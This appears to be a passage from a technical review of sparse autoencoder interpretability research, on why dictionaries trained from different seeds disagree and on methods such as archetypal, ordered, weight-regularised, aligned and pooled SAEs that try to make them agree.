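Training length helps to distinguish unfinished training from equally good tilings. If training were merely unfinished, the unstable share should keep falling towards zero as training continues. It would level off if the tilings were equally good, because more training gives no reason to prefer one over another, or if runs were stuck in different local optima. The stable share keeps rising slowly, so incomplete training is a better explanation for latents that reappear in some dictionaries but not in others.

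Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local optima, though they write that one might have expected these optima to have more latents in common. This explanation overlaps with arbitrary boundaries, because two equally good tilings are both optima of the same loss. But boundaries are arbitrary only if the solutions are equally good. The solutions in the synthetic plane are not, and whether those in real networks are remains an open question.

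Li's test on image models doesn't rule out tiles, even though weighted sums of another dictionary's latents almost never replaced a weakly matched latent. When a latent's arc straddles a boundary in the other dictionary, it overlaps two of that dictionary's latents, and a fixed sum of those two also fires outside the arc. In the example of eight arcs with a half-tile shift, the best such sum leaves an error of about 0.57, above Li's limit of 0.25, even though both dictionaries cover the whole circle.

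Stitching could separate some of these causes by adding an unmatched latent from one seed's dictionary to another's. Leask and colleagues did this with dictionaries of different sizes. If the second dictionary lacks the feature altogether, reconstruction error should fall. If its latents already cover the feature but divide it at different boundaries, or each represent part of it, the error should usually rise.

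### How to test it directly

The experiment would need at least 20 SAEs of one design, trained on the same activations in the same order and differing only in their starting weights. A second set with an L1 penalty would show whether the type of constraint matters. The curve formed by the years 1900 to 1999 would be a good test case. The days of the week would be a control, because with one latent per day, the gaps between days should keep the boundaries in the same places from one SAE to the next.

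For each curve, you would pick the latents by their activity on it, because decoder similarity works poorly for this. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, and could not sort them into the right groups by decoder cosine, but could by which latents fire together. You would then record the years at which a different latent becomes the strongest, and compare only dictionaries with the same number of tiles.

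If the position of the tiles is completely arbitrary, it should be uniformly distributed over one tile width across seeds. For twenty-year tiles, each boundary would then have a standard deviation of about 5.8 years. The ends of the century may constrain the boundaries somewhat, so a smaller spread would still partly support this explanation. The reconstructed curve and the final loss should be nearly the same for every seed. If the loss differs between seeds, some runs are stuck in worse solutions.

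Even a clear positive result would only establish the modest claim. To test the strong claim, you would have to sort all the latents in each dictionary into groups that fire together or exclude one another, and check which groups trace out a curve or surface. You would then compare the share of unmatched latents in those groups with the share of matched ones. If the shares are the same, curvature doesn't explain why some latents are unmatched.

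## Can dictionaries be made to agree?

Researchers have also tried to remove the disagreement between seeds. Most methods restrict which dictionaries training can produce, so separate runs have fewer ways to differ.

### Archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, studied image models. An ordinary decoder direction can point anywhere, including where there are no data, and they blame this freedom for the instability. An archetypal SAE instead makes every decoder direction a weighted average of real activations:

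$$D = WC$$

Each row of C is a reference point, and each row of W holds non-negative weights that add up to one, so the directions stay inside the convex hull of the reference points. Using all of the hundreds of millions of activations as reference points would take too much computation, so Fel and colleagues group them with k-means and use the 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version adds a correction of limited length to each direction.

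Relaxed archetypal SAEs appeared to make dictionaries agree much more closely, with little loss in variance explained. On the image model DINOv2, those with 2,000 latents had an average matched cosine of 0.93 between runs, compared with 0.54 for TopK SAEs, and explained 89.3% of the variance, compared with 89.5%. Two older factorisation methods were about as stable but explained only 55% and 67%.

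### Did the runs converge?

Brzozowski and Chung trace this stability to the starting weights. In the published code, W starts as the identity matrix and the correction starts at zero, so every decoder direction begins as one of the cluster centres. These centres are the same in every run, so any two runs start with identical dictionaries, although their encoder weights and data order differ. Paulo and Belrose instead varied the starting weights and fixed the data order.

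Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, meaning agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, meaning that runs with different starting points move closer together. Any method would be perfectly stable if you fixed every random choice, so only stabilisation is evidence that the data lead the runs to the same result.

In a test for stabilisation, archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160M started from random values for W and the corrections. The distance between two runs fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs reached 0.17 over the same number of tokens, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence.

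They also removed the constraint but kept the shared start, which turns the archetypal SAE into an ordinary TopK SAE that starts from the cluster centres:

| | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 explained variance | Pythia distance | Pythia explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

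The dictionaries agreed more and reconstructed better without the constraint. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried archetypal SAEs on text activations but couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

The way Fel and colleagues measured agreement may also have raised the scores. Directions close to uncentred data share a large average component, which makes them all look alike. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the activations, which would remove this component, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. There is some evidence of a shared component in the published results. The archetypal directions had a stable rank of 5.9, which means that a single direction accounts for about 17% of their total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. A shared component of that size would raise the cosines somewhat, but it couldn't produce a score of 0.93 by itself.

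The critique is convincing about where the reported stability came from, but less conclusive about whether the constraint could ever help, because the experiments covered one layer of Pythia and images of rabbits, with no search over settings. Archetypal SAEs may also have advantages that don't depend on comparing seeds. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and tested whether a single latent could detect each object. Accuracy was about 94% to 96% for archetypal SAEs and 80% to 83% for ordinary SAEs, though these dictionaries had only 9 to 20 latents.

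### Narrowing the choice during training

The ordered SAE of Wang and colleagues extends the Matryoshka SAE. Instead of a handful of nested dictionaries, it has one for every latent:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{N} p(\ell)\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:\ell}\|^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:\ell}$ is the reconstruction from the first ℓ latents, and p(ℓ) is the weight that training gives to that length. The first latent has to be useful alone, the second has to add to the first, and so on. Matching ignores the order of the latents, so fixing the order improves agreement only if it also changes which latents the SAE learns.

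Wang and colleagues give a theorem that minimising this loss recovers the true dictionary, with the most common latents first, if the dictionary meets the spark condition described earlier. As stated, the theorem is too strong, because one broad latent can give a lower loss than two correct ones. Suppose the data have two true directions with a cosine of 0.8, one on 60% of inputs and the other on 40%, always with strength one. One latent can be active at a time, and both lengths have equal weight. With the true dictionary, the first latent alone reconstructs nothing on 40% of inputs, while the two latents together reconstruct every input, so the average loss is 0.2. If the first latent is used on every input instead, the error on those 40% is 0.36 at both lengths, so the average loss is 0.144.

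Ordering worked well on artificial data with 100 known features. The average matched cosine between seeds was 0.66, compared with 0.57 for ordinary TopK SAEs, and the match with the true features rose from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma 2 2B, ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents agreed less on average than Matryoshka SAEs. Only the early latents agreed better, and their advantage over one Matryoshka version disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048. Reconstruction was also slightly worse. The runs used different seeds, so their starting weights were presumably independent. One possible reason for the weaker result is that Wang and colleagues didn't freeze the latents one by one on Gemma, starting with the first, as they had on the artificial data.

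*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* instead adds a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. The decoder directions have a fixed length, so the penalty only shrinks the encoder. A latent survives if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty on its encoder weights.

The experiment compared TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds. Each decoder started as a copy of its own encoder, but the runs didn't share starting weights. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, the share of live latents that matched rose from under 2% to about 35%.

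However, about 90% of the latents died. With 40 active latents per token, only 1,699 were left. The number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, so most of the percentage gain comes from the smaller total. The researchers suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn much the same ones, but they didn't train one. The starting figure of under 2% is far below the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on a larger Pythia model, which suggests that the unpenalised SAEs were unusually unstable.

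The penalty also seemed to make latents more useful for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. Steering had the expected effect in 13.0% of tests, up from 6.3% without the penalty. But the researchers could test only latents with a valid explanation, and 115 of the 300 they sampled from the penalised SAE had none. Counting those as failures would lower the 13.0% to 8.0%.

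The critics of archetypal SAEs have a remedy of their own. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, fix the inner product of each latent's encoder weights **w**ᵢ and decoder direction **d**ᵢ at one. If an activation is three times **d**ᵢ, the encoder then responds with a strength of three, apart from any offset. In ordinary SAEs, many latents have an inner product near one, but a substantial group are near zero, and Brzozowski and Chung regard these as artifacts of training. They enforce the rule by training a free vector **a**ᵢ and adding the right multiple of the decoder direction:

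$$\mathbf{w}_i = \mathbf{a}_i + \frac{1 - \mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|^2}\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

This adds no settings to tune. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents, dictionaries from different seeds were closer together throughout training than those of ordinary TopK SAEs. The runs started from different weights, so this is evidence that they converged. Reconstruction also improved, and the share of dead latents in L1 SAEs with 4,096 latents fell from about 20% to almost none. Dead latents match poorly, so having fewer could explain part of the better agreement.

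When few latents were active, aligned SAEs on Gemma were slightly worse at isolating an unwanted concept for removal. Of the three changes to training, this one has the best evidence, although that evidence comes from only two small models.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead reweighted the reconstruction error so that errors in directions where activations vary little counted for more. This reduced instability but made explained variance much lower.

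### Pooling latents from many seeds

You can also train the SAEs as usual and then select the latents that recur across them. Gerasimov and colleagues go through the latents of several GPT-2 SAEs in turn and add each one to a pool, unless its cosine similarity to a latent already there is at least 0.7. They then estimate how often each pooled latent reappears in the source SAEs, put the 16,384 that recur most often into a new SAE, and train it on about two million tokens. The source SAEs had independent starting weights but were trained on the same data in the same order.

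A modest number of source SAEs was enough to remove most of the unstable latents, and the pooled SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It was slightly better at detecting known concepts with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656), and its latents had better explanation scores (0.850 against 0.818). It did somewhat worse on two tests of removing a concept (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107).

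The main drawback is compute. Each source SAE trained on a billion tokens, so training a pool of ten takes about ten times as much compute as training one. Selection also discards latents that rarely recur, even if they are interpretable, like the one for court citations. Someone who cares more about coverage could instead use an ensembling method, mentioned by Gerasimov and colleagues, that keeps all the latents from every run.

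The pooled SAE's high stability is partly guaranteed, because the researchers selected its latents for reappearing in other SAEs. A stronger test would be to build two pools from separate sets of seeds and compare them. Longer training might also undo some of the gain, given the drift described earlier towards less reproducible directions.

### Agreement on an arbitrary boundary

If data are spread evenly around a circle, rotating an SAE leaves its loss unchanged, as shown earlier. Rotation also doesn't change the size of the weights, the inner product of a latent's encoder and decoder, or the reconstruction from the first few latents. Weight penalties, aligned training and ordering therefore leave the boundaries on such a circle arbitrary.

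Archetypal SAEs with shared cluster centres would all divide the circle at the same boundaries. Those boundaries would still be arbitrary, because the random start of the k-means run that produced the centres determines them.

SAEs trained from independent starts can converge on the same latents even if those latents don't describe the network. For example, a training rule that slightly rewarded decoder directions for lining up with the first two coordinates of the activations could lead separate runs to the same boundaries, but those boundaries would come from the rule and not from anything the network represents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* describes an earlier method, Mutual Feature Regularization, which trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar latents. Because this makes agreement part of the training objective, agreement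 between these SAEs is much weaker evidence that their latents describe the network.

An arbitrary division can still be useful as a convention, because researchers who share one published dictionary can compare results about the same latents. Whether a boundary means anything needs a separate test, such as checking whether the model behaves differently on either side of it, as it does for letters and digits in base64.

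### Comparing groups of latents

When groups of latents are compared, the boundaries between individual latents don't have to match. In the earlier example, two dictionaries each covered a circle with eight arcs, shifted by half an arc. Replacing one latent with its match gave an error of 1.08 by Li's formula, far above the limit of 0.25. If all eight latents are replaced with the other eight, the squared difference between the two reconstructions is sin² 22.5°, or about 0.15, at every point on the circle. The error by Li's formula is also about 0.15, which is below the limit, so the two groups are interchangeable even though no individual latents are.

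In a real dictionary, you first have to find the groups. Decoder similarity is a poor guide, because tiles on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, and latents that act as axes for a curve can be at right angles, just like unrelated latents. Bhalla and colleagues use firing patterns instead, in four steps:

1. For each token, record whether each latent fires, with sᵢ = 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't.
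2. Fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, to these patterns.
3. Link latents by the strength of their interaction in the model, ignoring its sign, and split the resulting network into tightly connected groups.
4. Check whether the activations of each group lie mostly in a few dimensions, as they should if the group represents a curve or surface.

The Ising model gives each pattern of firing a probability, whose logarithm is

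$$\ln p(\mathbf{s}) = \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j - \ln Z$$

The constant Z makes the probabilities of all patterns add up to one. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how latents i and j affect each other when every other latent is held fixed. Switching latent j from off to on multiplies the odds that latent i fires by exp(4Jᵢⱼ). A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about seven, and −0.5 divides them by about seven.

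Holding the other latents fixed removes indirect links. For example, latents for "plaintiff" and "appeal" may often fire together just because both words occur in legal text. If a third latent for legal text accounts for this, the coupling between the first two should be close to zero. Bhalla and colleagues fit the model by predicting each latent's state from the others, because calculating Z requires a sum over every possible pattern, which is impossible for a large dictionary.

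Latents that act as shared axes for a curve fire together, so their couplings are positive, while separate tiles exclude one another and have negative couplings. The diluted representations that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama have both. The third step therefore ignores the sign, so that tiles that never fire together still end up in the same group.

This search found the curve for scientific uncertainty mentioned earlier. It used a BatchTopK SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and recovered known features including temperature, colours and political bias. In the earlier test on nine latents, where decoder cosine failed, the Ising couplings sorted the latents well, but so did the simpler measure of how often one latent fires when another does. The test used too few latents to show whether the Ising model is worth the extra effort.

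Bhalla and colleagues are cautious about the method because many latents are mixed, responding to several things. A latent that fires on both part of the colour curve and something unrelated can link two unrelated groups, and the third step can put it in only one of them. They call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution", and would prefer new methods that treat curves and surfaces as basic units from the start.

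When groups are compared between seeds, larger groups agree more easily. In the extreme case, where each whole dictionary is one group, any two SAEs that reconstruct well will agree. A fair comparison would therefore find the groups separately in each dictionary and include random groups of the same size as a baseline.

### What to report and which dictionary to use

Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for other ways to find canonical units or choose the dictionary size that suits their task. Paulo and Belrose see an SAE's latents as a useful way to decompose activations, not as a universal list of the model's features. On this view, a dictionary can be useful even if another seed would have produced a different one.

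Song and colleagues reply that many uses of SAEs assume more than that. If you steer a model with a latent, or remove one to reduce bias, you usually want the result to hold for more than one training run. They recommend that anyone who designs or publishes SAEs report agreement between seeds alongside reconstruction and sparsity. In their experiments, two or three runs were enough to give a stable average. Agreement can also help in choosing k, because a larger k always looks better if you judge by reconstruction alone.

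For a single applied study, they accept that longer training or a wider search over settings may be a better use of the available compute. In that case, they ask researchers to list the missing comparison as a limitation.

These positions are easy to combine. You can choose a dictionary for its usefulness and then check important findings with a second one trained from independent starting weights. If a finding depends on one latent that doesn't appear in the second dictionary, the next step is to test whether a group of latents there has the same effect.

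An average score is hard to interpret without the matching rule, the source of randomness and the number of dead latents. Dead latents matter because they affect the percentage of latents that are shared. With the weight penalty, that percentage rose more than tenfold while the number of shared latents roughly doubled. A breakdown by firing frequency also helps, because agreement among latents that fire often can hide disagreement among those that fire rarely.

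Song and colleagues warn that agreement does not prove an explanation is correct, because a latent can appear in every run and still have a misleading description. They also point out that selecting consistent latents favours common patterns. Features related to minority groups, languages with little training text or infrequent behaviours may be less consistent, so researchers who keep only the stable latents could overlook them.
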